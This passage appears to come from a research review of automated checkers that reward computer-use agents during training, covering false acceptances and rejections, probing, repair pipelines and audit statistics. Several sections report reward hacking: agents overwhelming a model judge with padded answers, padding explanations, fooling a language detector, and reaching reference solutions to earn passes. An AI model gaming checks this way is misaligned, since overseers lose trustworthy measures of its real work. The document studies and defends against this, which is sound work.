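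An agent can also carry such a habit over from an earlier stage of training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which language models first imitated solutions to a programming task and then practised it with reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the imitated solutions exploited the tests, but two of the six models began to do so within 100 steps, and their true scores collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models discovered exploits, but their true scores levelled off rather than collapsing. Several interface pipelines also start by training agents to imitate attempts that a generated checker has passed, so a small share of false acceptances at that stage could have a disproportionate effect.

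### Reports from agents that act in software

Gupta and Joshi conclude that nobody has yet systematically studied how checker errors affect the training of agents that carry out tasks in software. Two teams have at least reported what they saw while training their own agents.

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) used a model judge to reward desktop and phone agents. In their experiments, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. They suggest that a passed attempt guides the agent more specifically, because it shows what to do, whereas a failed attempt mostly shows what to avoid. A wrongly passed attempt therefore steers the agent towards a particular mistake.

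The judge is designed to be strict. It receives every screenshot, because some results can be seen only by comparing two screens. It doesn't receive the agent's own comments, since the agent may claim a success that never happened. The judge also gives several verdicts on each attempt, and the attempt passes only if a majority are positive or, in a stricter version, all of them are. The stricter version will reject more real successes, which is reasonable if false acceptances are the worse error.

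Other experiments don't all support that ranking. The programming results of Rad and colleagues agree with it, by a margin of 1.4 percentage points. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics in which random false rejections did more damage than false acceptances. The ranking may depend on the task, on how often the agent succeeds, and on whether it can learn to trigger false acceptances.

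The second report, *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent that did learn to trigger them. Researchers at Meta built a simulated phone with twelve apps, such as email, calendar and shopping. Agents operate it through function calls instead of the screen, so the report is indirect evidence about interface agents. The checker compares every action that changes something with a list of required actions. Identifiers have to match exactly, while a model judge compares free text such as the body of a message.

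*ARE* (2025), an earlier report on the same platform, reports that an agent trained with this checker as its reward learned to exploit it in search tasks. The only action to check in these tasks is the agent's answer to the user, so the verdict depended heavily on the model judge. The agent filled its answers with increasingly complicated content, which overwhelmed the judge and made it pass wrong answers. The researchers then had the judge also assess the style of the text, using the same criteria for every task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

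On a fixed sample of 450 attempts labelled by people, 99% of those the published checker accepted were real successes, compared with 53% for a model judge working alone. Froger and colleagues report that this judge recognised 83% of successes, which implies that it also accepted about a third of failures. If its errors were random, about half of the training signal would remain. During training, however, the agent fooled an early version of the published checker, in which the judge had a much narrower role than when working alone. A checker's error rate on a labelled sample may not hold during training, because the agent may produce kinds of attempts that the sample lacks.

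### Could a reward curve reveal the problem?

Wang, Lu and colleagues reported that training on CUA-Gym's tasks was stable, and took the absence of sudden collapses as a sign that its checkers were sound. But successful reward hacking makes the reward rise, as in the euro example, so a collapse would show only in a separate measure of success.

Arunkumar and colleagues had such a measure. They trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain the decisions of access-control rules, which determine whether an AI agent may perform an action. These rules have only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which facts determine each decision. One flawed checker rewarded explanations that cited enough facts to justify the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant facts, so the models learned to pad their explanations with them. By the end of training, the flawed checker gave them a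 score of 0.94, while their true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67.

Two models trained with the exact checker finished with true scores of 0.84 and 0.91. Ranking the runs by the scores from their own checkers would have put the hacked model first. This experiment is very different from interface work, but the problem is general, because a reward curve is calculated from the checker's verdicts, which may be wrong.

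The CUA-Gym agents' scores rose on OSWorld-Verified, which uses human-written checkers. This is better evidence against widespread cheating, but it doesn't rule out milder problems. In the arithmetic experiments, the model trained with the polite opening word did much better than before training, but scored more than 20 points below the result of clean training. An agent could likewise learn real skills on most tasks and shortcuts on the rest. It could also learn to ignore side effects, which neither the generated checkers nor the human-written ones reliably detect.

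A more direct test is to have people or an independent checker review the same attempts at several stages of training. If the reward keeps rising while the independently measured success rate levels off or falls, the agent is probably exploiting the checker. A constant gap between the two suggests a milder problem, as in Zhang's experiment, where the tests inflated the reward without changing what the model learned.

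### What false rejections do

A false rejection penalizes an agent for doing the task correctly. The over-strict euro checker scores a correct attempt in the German format no higher than a real failure, so the agent learns to avoid a valid way of doing the task. It can still improve at the task by using the format that the checker accepts. But it learns a habit that the instruction doesn't call for, which could cause it to fail in a program that offers only the German format.

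Models can learn to work around even severe false rejections. In one arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its score rose, though later than with a correct checker. OLMo kept writing in English and learned to add text that misled the language detector, which is a kind of exploit.

Models also end up weaker when ordinary mathematics checkers reject correct answers during training. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and that most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. A model trained on the faulty verdicts scored 51.8%, while one trained with a second check on rejected answers reached 54.5%.

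If the checker rejects every approach the agent knows, the agent learns nothing, just as if the task were impossible. Rejecting only some correct attempts is nearly as wasteful. Suppose an agent formats the column correctly in 60% of attempts but chooses the German format in nine out of ten of those. The strict checker passes only 6% of its attempts, so 61% of groups of eight attempts would contain no pass. With a correct checker, only about 2% of groups would contain only passes or only failures.

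Such verdicts also distort a curriculum, with effects that depend on how it uses them. WebRL drops tasks when the predicted chance of success is below 5%, so it might discard this one even though the agent can already do it. UI-Mate's sampler gives extra practice in domains with low success rates. If several checkers for the same application are too strict, the agent appears weak there and practises more of the tasks with faulty verdicts. A system that writes easier tasks after failures would simplify work that the agent had already mastered.

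CUA-Gym's second score, from a model judge, provides some protection against discarding such tasks, but the judge could apply the same narrow interpretation of the instruction as the checker.

### Unearned passes and deliberate exploitation

An agent can pass a faulty checker through an honest mistake. For example, an agent that misreads "format as euros" as "convert to euros" and multiplies the amounts passes the short euro checker printed earlier. Another agent might search for the checker's expected answer and copy it. Neither agent should pass, but the two cases need different repairs.

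In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for attempts at benchmark tasks. They call a pass "unearned" if the attempt doesn't demonstrate the ability the task is meant to test. They call it a "violation" only if the record also shows that the agent used a specific method to get round the evaluation or misrepresent its work, that it chose the method knowingly, and that the method was connected to the grade. They don't require separate evidence of intent when the act is deceptive in itself. Passes that lack this evidence remain unearned, and the weakness may lie entirely in the checker.

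Language models applied these definitions to 3,810 passing attempts, mostly at programming, command-line and tool-use tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. It was 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for its GPT-6 Astra. Many of the violations involved unintended access to reference solutions. Luo and colleagues caution that the test conditions differed between models, so the figures don't measure how inclined each model is to cheat.

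People also find the distinction difficult. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 34 when deciding only whether a pass was legitimate. When they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes, one was consistently stricter and they agreed on 31, all of which the models labelled the same way.

An accidental pass and a deliberate one get the same reward in training, so an agent can learn a shortcut without ever planning to cheat. An accidental shortcut, such as misreading one instruction, may help with only a few tasks, but a deliberate habit of looking for the expected answer can earn reward wherever the agent can reach that answer. Luo and colleagues cite a report from DeepSeek that agents in its production training looked for answers through unintended paths in their environments. An interface agent that can only click and type probably has fewer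 such paths than one that can also run commands, as OS-Helix's agents can.

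## How are faulty checkers found and repaired?

During training, an agent produces thousands of end states that the checker's author never saw. Developers try to find the ones the checker would misjudge before the agent does. They can build extra test states, get a second judgment of real attempts, or have people review a sample.

### Two more kinds of test state

*UI-Mate* starts with tasks that already meet the two-state condition and adds two kinds of probe. A hard-negative probe alters a successful final state so that it is wrong but still looks plausible, and a checker that accepts it is too loose. An alternative-positive probe reaches the goal in a different legitimate way, and a checker that rejects the resulting state is too strict. The pipeline also splits the overall verdict into one result per requirement, which shows which test caused a mistake.

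Evidence from outside interface work suggests that testing checkers on hard negatives can reveal many faults. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues examined the official checkers of τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which agents change a company's database through function calls. They made hard negatives, called "near-misses", from each reference solution by removing one step or slightly changing one value. On the 122 tasks that require a database change (another 24 do not), the checkers rejected every attempt that did nothing. But on 33 of those 122 tasks (27%), the checker accepted at least one near-miss. On those 33 tasks, it rejected only 53% of the near-misses on average.

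The same audit also tested the checkers on alternative correct solutions, and no checker rejected one. However, these solutions only added something harmless to the reference solution, such as an extra lookup. Solutions that reached the goal in a completely different way would have been a harder test.

When a probe or a real attempt reveals a problem with a task, UI-Mate's pipeline tries to repair the task instead of discarding it. The fault may lie outside the checker. For example, a setting might not survive the program's startup, or the program might store a valid result in an unexpected form. The repair can therefore change the setup, the reference state, the checker or an ambiguous instruction. After each change, the pipeline repeats the two-state test and the probes. It reverts a change that fixes one problem but makes the checker less able to read the state or less faithful to the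 task. The pipeline limits the number of repairs and admits a task to reinforcement learning only if both positive and negative tests support its checker.

### Repairing the euro checker

The short euro checker printed earlier tests whether each cell in column D holds a number and has a format code containing "€" and `#,##0.00`. Three hard negatives and two alternative positives expose its known faults. A 1 means the checker accepts the state.

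| Probe | Correct verdict | Old checker | Repaired checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts multiplied by 0.9, then formatted | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Amounts shown with three decimals | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Column D correct, column B erased | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| German format, 1234.5 shown as 1,234.50 € | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Format code `[$€-2] #,###.00`, 1234.5 shown as €1,234.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The repaired checker compares the workbook with a copy of the original and reads what a user would see rather than the underlying format code.

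```
open the saved workbook; if it does not open, return 0
for each cell outside D2 to D900:
    if its typed value or formula differs from the original, return 0
for each cell from D2 to D900:
    if its value is not the original number, return 0
    read the text that the spreadsheet program displays for the cell
    if the text does not contain "€", return 0
    if the text does not show exactly two decimals, return 0
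    if the amount is 1,000 or more and the text has no thousands separator, return 0
return 1
```

The repaired checker still rejects a format that displays "EUR 1,234.50", which an agent might choose. This is arguably a correct solution, because the instruction specifies euros but not the symbol. Changing the instruction to require the € sign would fix this better than changing the code again.

### A second opinion on a frozen attempt

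Probes cover only the mistakes and alternatives that their author thought of, but real attempts reveal others. For each application in OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues had a strong agent attempt about 15 tasks of easy or moderate difficulty, and they saved every trajectory and final state. A model judge assesses whether each requirement was met, and the checker evaluates the same final state. The pipeline then examines each disagreement to determine whether the checker was at fault.

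If the checker was at fault, a model may change the checker's code, the inspection commands it relies on or their documentation. The task, the trajectory and the final state stay frozen, so the model can't remove a disagreement by making the task easier. The revised checker then runs again on the saved state.

One of these tasks was to import three photos into the program darktable, tag them and rate them. The judge found that the agent had met all ten requirements, but the checker marked four as failed, all of which concerned the tag. The checker looked for the list of tags in `library.db`, but the installed version of darktable kept it in `data.db`. The query produced an error, which the checker treated as proof that the tag didn't exist. A single round of repair corrected all four verdicts. A sound checker would also have distinguished a missing tag from a failed query.

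The checker and the judge disagreed in 159 of the 450 calibration runs. Of the 76 cases that Wei and colleagues traced to the checker, the pipeline repaired 47 in one round, 15 in two and 6 in three. It did not repair the other eight within its three-round limit.

A repair counts as successful when the checker agrees with the judge, so the process could copy the judge's mistakes into the checker. This is a real risk because the judge agreed with people less often than the repaired checkers did. But the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with people by about nine points, which suggests that most repairs were improvements.

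The method can't detect a mistake that the judge and the checker both make. It is also better at finding checkers that are too strict than ones that are too loose, because a strong agent succeeds at most easy tasks and so produces few failures that a loose checker could wrongly accept.

### One test case for every requirement

CUA-SEE rewrites its benchmark tasks in every round, so their checkers have to change too. Wang and colleagues have a model list each task's requirements separately, including what must stay unchanged and what the agent must not do. Each requirement that the checker can observe gets its own checkpoint, a small test that reports the expected and actual values. When a task changes, the model keeps, modifies or removes each old checkpoint and adds new ones. If the application's exported state can't show whether a requirement holds, the pipeline records a gap instead of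 using a weak substitute, such as testing whether a file exists.

The pipeline also runs negative test cases for individual checkpoints. In the euro task, one case might show dollar signs and another three decimal places. These cases are more demanding than a single hard negative, which a checker rejects if any one of its tests fails, even if the others can never fail. But they can't cover a requirement the model overlooked, because that requirement has no checkpoint.

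Cross-review between two isolated agents is meant to find such omissions. One agent produces a finished state, then reviews the checkpoints for missing requirements and pointless tests. The other agent, which writes the checker, reviews whether that state completes the task, without seeing how the first agent produced it. Unlike in CUA-Gym, each agent can challenge the other's work.

The generated tasks average 4.8 checkpoints each. Test cases that rely on the application's exported state can't detect what the export leaves out, and these omissions were a common cause of the wrong verdicts in the human audit. Wang and colleagues report that the main cost came from the material the model had to read to rewrite the tasks, rather than from generating checkers. Their runs allowed up to 45 minutes per task.

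### Preventing faults and reading the code

Veritas is a harness, the instructions, tools and steps that surround a coding model, and is meant to prevent faults while the model writes the checker. Zhang and colleagues tested it on tasks that don't involve interfaces, so their results are indirect evidence about interface agents.

The harness first gives the model an exact description of what the checker can read, such as the messages and the database before and after an attempt. If this evidence can't show whether a requirement was met, the model must declare that requirement unchecked. For tasks where the checker can read the agent's actions, the model can search a library of 19,603 rules for duties that the task doesn't mention, such as asking a customer to confirm a refund before issuing it. The model follows nine principles when writing tests, including that each test should be as loose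 as possible while still separating correct from incorrect work.

The harness then runs the finished checker. If it crashes or accepts a result known to be wrong, the model gets one chance to rewrite it.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with certified official verdicts using Cohen's kappa and counted missing verdicts as wrong. With the model GLM-5.2, Veritas reached 0.79 on τ²-bench, while the best of seven ordinary harnesses reached 0.73. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 0.47 and 0.39. On τ²-bench, Veritas used no more tokens than the plain version of the coding harness it is built on.

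Removing the writing principles lowered the τ²-bench score to 0.25, compared with 0.56 for that plain version. The model used the extra information to add tests that rejected correct work, so more tests don't necessarily make a checker more accurate. The advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own harness scored higher than Veritas on all three benchmarks that are scored by running programs and had results available.

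Zhang and colleagues also tried testing each checker on artificial wrong attempts, much as UI-Mate does with its hard negatives. They dropped this step because it didn't produce a statistically significant improvement that a second run confirmed, which was their rule for accepting changes. Such a strict rule could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is still a reason not to assume that probing checkers for faults always improves them.

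A model can also read a finished checker and look for weaknesses in its code. Zhang and colleagues had one do this for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. It reported 723 possible faults. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 remained. To test 70 of these, the researchers built wrong or unusual solutions and ran them through the real checkers. They confirmed 36 faults and refuted two. Nearly all the remaining tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks.

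In total, they confirmed faults in 27 of the 82 tasks. In one task, which involved assigning transactions to customers, the checker compared only five totals and gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". Reading the code can reveal such a gap before an agent encounters it by chance, but only a small share of the reports were confirmed, so developers need to run the counterexample.

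### Checkers that inspect the environment

Developers can have a second agent judge an attempt afterwards instead of writing a checker program in advance. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VAGEN, which gives this agent tools to inspect both the trajectory and the live environment. VAGEN works in up to three stages.

1. It reads the last screenshot and a summary of the first agent's actions. The summary leaves out that agent's plans and reasoning, which may contain false claims.
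2. If the evidence is unclear, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If that isn't enough, it runs commands or operates the software itself.

It can open the order history to check an order in an online shop. For the euro task, it could reopen the saved workbook and scroll to row 900, which may not appear in any earlier screenshot.

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on attempts at 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the checking agent. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 92.9% of the attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 93.4% of those by the weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. ZeroGUI's method of judging screenshots, run with the same model, reached 83.7% and 86.7%. Removing the tools for inspecting the environment lowered VAGEN's accuracy on Claude's attempts by 4.6 points, measured against the benchmark's own checkers.

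The better verdicts also produced a better agent. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on about 6,000 AgentSynth tasks, changing only the source of the reward. Training with VAGEN raised the agent's OSWorld-Verified score from 22.4% to 34.3%, while training with ProRe, an earlier checking agent, raised it to 30.5%. This comparison links checker accuracy to an interface agent's progress more directly than the audits and arithmetic experiments described earlier.

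VAGEN's main drawback is the amount of interaction it needs. It took an average of 17.4 steps to check each of Claude's attempts, which themselves averaged 28.5 steps. With 16 attempts at every task, these checks take a lot of time on virtual machines, whereas a program can check a file in seconds.

A checking agent can also change the evidence, for example by saving the workbook before it reads the file. When Cui and colleagues want several verdicts on the same attempt, they restrict the agent to reading, so they don't have to restore the environment between checks. A majority vote of the verdicts was more accurate than a single verdict.

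For longer tasks, *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attempts by the same model. The tasks involve documents, spreadsheets and code rather than operating a screen. One verifier searches the source files for evidence on the points where the attempts differ. Another looks for errors and omissions in the points where they agree. A third step reviews both sets of findings, selects the best attempt and revises it. All three use the model that made the attempts, without a reference answer.

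In one worked example, two reports give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and a third gives 120 million. One verifier finds that the lower figure comes from an outdated draft. The other finds that all three reports use the wrong currency and should give the amount in euros. Comparing the reports with each other would have revealed only the difference in amounts.

Across five benchmarks, VeriHarness raised average scores over a single attempt by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. Selecting an attempt without revising it accounted for more than four of those points. A simpler verifier with the same file access achieved only about half of the gain from selection, so file access doesn't explain the whole gain. The method is expensive because it requires ten attempts before checking begins. The team spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4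 each. Because VeriHarness improves a result instead of issuing a pass or fail, these gains don't measure how well it would work as a training reward.

### Comparing the whole state before and after

An ordinary state checker looks for the changes that a task requires. Comparing the whole state also reveals changes that nobody asked for. If Δ is the set of changes between the initial and final states, Q the required changes and H a set of harmless ones, the checker should accept an attempt only when

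Q ⊆ Δ ⊆ Q ∪ H

The left side means that every required change happened, and the right side means that any other changes were harmless. This condition would catch the extra form fields that Abrich's altered runs left behind in WorkArena, and the duplicate payment requests in AppWorld. The repaired euro checker applies the idea to the contents of a workbook, but not to other files on the computer.

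H, the set of harmless changes the checker allows, is hard to choose. If H is empty, the final state must match the reference exactly. An agent that widens column D to fit the euro signs would then fail, and so might one whose spreadsheet program adds the workbook to a list of recent files. Developers can find some harmless changes by opening and saving the workbook without doing the task, then recording what changed. But if H is too broad, the checker will miss real damage. In Echoverse, a language model chooses H.

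Comparison also fails when the correct outcome is to change nothing, as in the 24 tasks set aside in the τ²-bench audit. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state as the reference solution does, and it received full marks on 23 of these tasks. Such tasks need a separate test of what the agent told the customer.

Like any check of the final state, the comparison can't detect destructive steps that still lead to the right result. It also misses anything that doesn't change the recorded state, such as a message sent through an outside service.

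### Which tests find which faults?

In the table, "yes" means that a test is suited to finding that kind of fault, though it will miss any fault that none of its examples triggers. A second opinion can come from a model judge or from an agent that inspects the environment.

| Fault in the checker | Two states | Hard negative | Alternative positive | Second opinion on a real attempt | Whole-state comparison | Human review |
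|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong result | Rarely | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Rejects a valid alternative | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads the wrong file or database | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps an old answer after a reset | If repeated after the reset | No | If built after the reset | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ignores damage elsewhere | No | If the probe includes damage | No | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
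| Accepts a destructive route to the right result | No | No | No | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Shares a misreading with the reference state | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Yes |

The two-state test catches a checker that reads the wrong file, but only if the real program produced the reference state. If a script put the data where the checker expects it, the script and the checker would share the same error, and the checker would pass the test. Reviewers need to see the trajectory as well as the final state to notice that a task was completed through destructive steps, and even then they may miss side effects.

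### Blind spots that models share

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to deal with. Suppose a model reads "format as euros" as an instruction to convert the amounts. If the same model writes the probes, it may label a workbook with converted amounts as an alternative positive and one with the original amounts as a hard negative. The faulty checker would then pass every test. UI-Mate warns that a reference state and its checker can share such a "semantic blind spot", so its pipeline repeats the reasoning about the task separately from the original generation.

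Attempts made in separate conversations can still share the same mistakes. For VeriHarness, Zhang and colleagues examined ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at professional tasks. When all ten agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%. A majority vote would therefore often have picked a wrong answer even when a right one was available.

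The precision, recall and accuracy published for VAGEN imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly accepted about 11% of its own failed attempts, but only about 5% of those by UI-TARS. Claude may be more likely to accept mistakes it would make itself, but it is also the stronger agent, so its failures may be harder to spot.

There is better evidence that giving a model a different role helps. VeriHarness uses one model throughout, yet its verifiers found and corrected enough errors to raise scores on all five benchmarks. The verifiers could check claims against source files and had instructions to look for particular kinds of error. The results don't show how much of the gain came from separating the roles and how much from the instructions.

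Using another model family should help when its mistakes differ, but they may not. In one Veritas case study, models from two families wrote checkers for the same command-line task. Both models guessed an exact answer that the task didn't require, and both checkers rejected the reference solution. CUA-SEE lacks even this protection, because GPT-5.5 writes both its tasks and its checkers.

The benefit of using two models depends on how much their errors overlap. If each model misreads 5% of instructions and their errors are independent, both misread the same instruction only 0.25% of the time. If the second model also misreads half of the instructions that the first misreads, that figure rises to 2.5%. To estimate the overlap, developers would need correct labels that don't come from either model.

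Evidence from the software can also expose a shared mistake. The darktable fault was discovered because the real program stored its tags somewhere the checker's author hadn't expected. But a database doesn't record what the user meant by an ambiguous instruction, so people have to review the task to find that kind of mistake.

### What a human audit can promise

Suppose people examine n failed attempts, chosen independently and at random, and find that the checker rejected all of them. If its true rate of false acceptance is b, the chance of such a clean result is

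(1 − b)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the reviewers find no false acceptances in 60 failed attempts, the upper bound on the rate is about 5%, and with 300 attempts it is about 1%. If they find one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need roughly 95 failed attempts to keep it at 5%.

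Only attempts that really failed count towards n. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, reviewers have to examine about 150 attempts to find 60 failures. They can't save effort by looking only at attempts the checker rejected, because those can't include a false acceptance. The calculation also assumes the reviewers judge each attempt correctly, so a failure they overlook could hide a fault in the checker.

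The failures should also come from many tasks, because sixty attempts at the euro task would provide almost no evidence about the other tasks' checkers. Even a proper random sample gives only an average error rate for the whole collection, and the errors may be concentrated in a few faulty checkers.

For developers who only want to filter demonstrations, it is easier to review the attempts that the checker accepted. If 60 randomly chosen accepted attempts are all real successes, with 95% confidence, at most about 5% of all accepted attempts are failures. This result bounds the share of bad examples in the training data, but not the share of failed attempts that the checker accepts.

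Either bound applies only to attempts like those in the sample. Suppose 1% of an agent's failures use a shortcut that the checker always accepts. A sample of 60 failures has a 55% chance of containing none of them. The audit then finds no false acceptances, and its bound of 5% is correct for that agent. But if training turns the shortcut into the agent's usual method, the false-acceptance rate can rise far above 5% without any change to the checker.

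Once developers have changed a checker to handle a set of attempts, those attempts are no longer an independent test of it. Developers can still use them to confirm that the repair worked on the known cases, but they need a new sample of attempts to calculate a new bound.

Developers can repeat the audit during training, each time with fresh failures from the current agent. Each result applies only to the agent at that point, and repeating the audit makes it more likely that at least one sample will be misleadingly clean by chance. To have 95% confidence in ten audits together, developers need 99.5% confidence in each, which takes about 106 clean failures instead of 60 for the same 5% bound.
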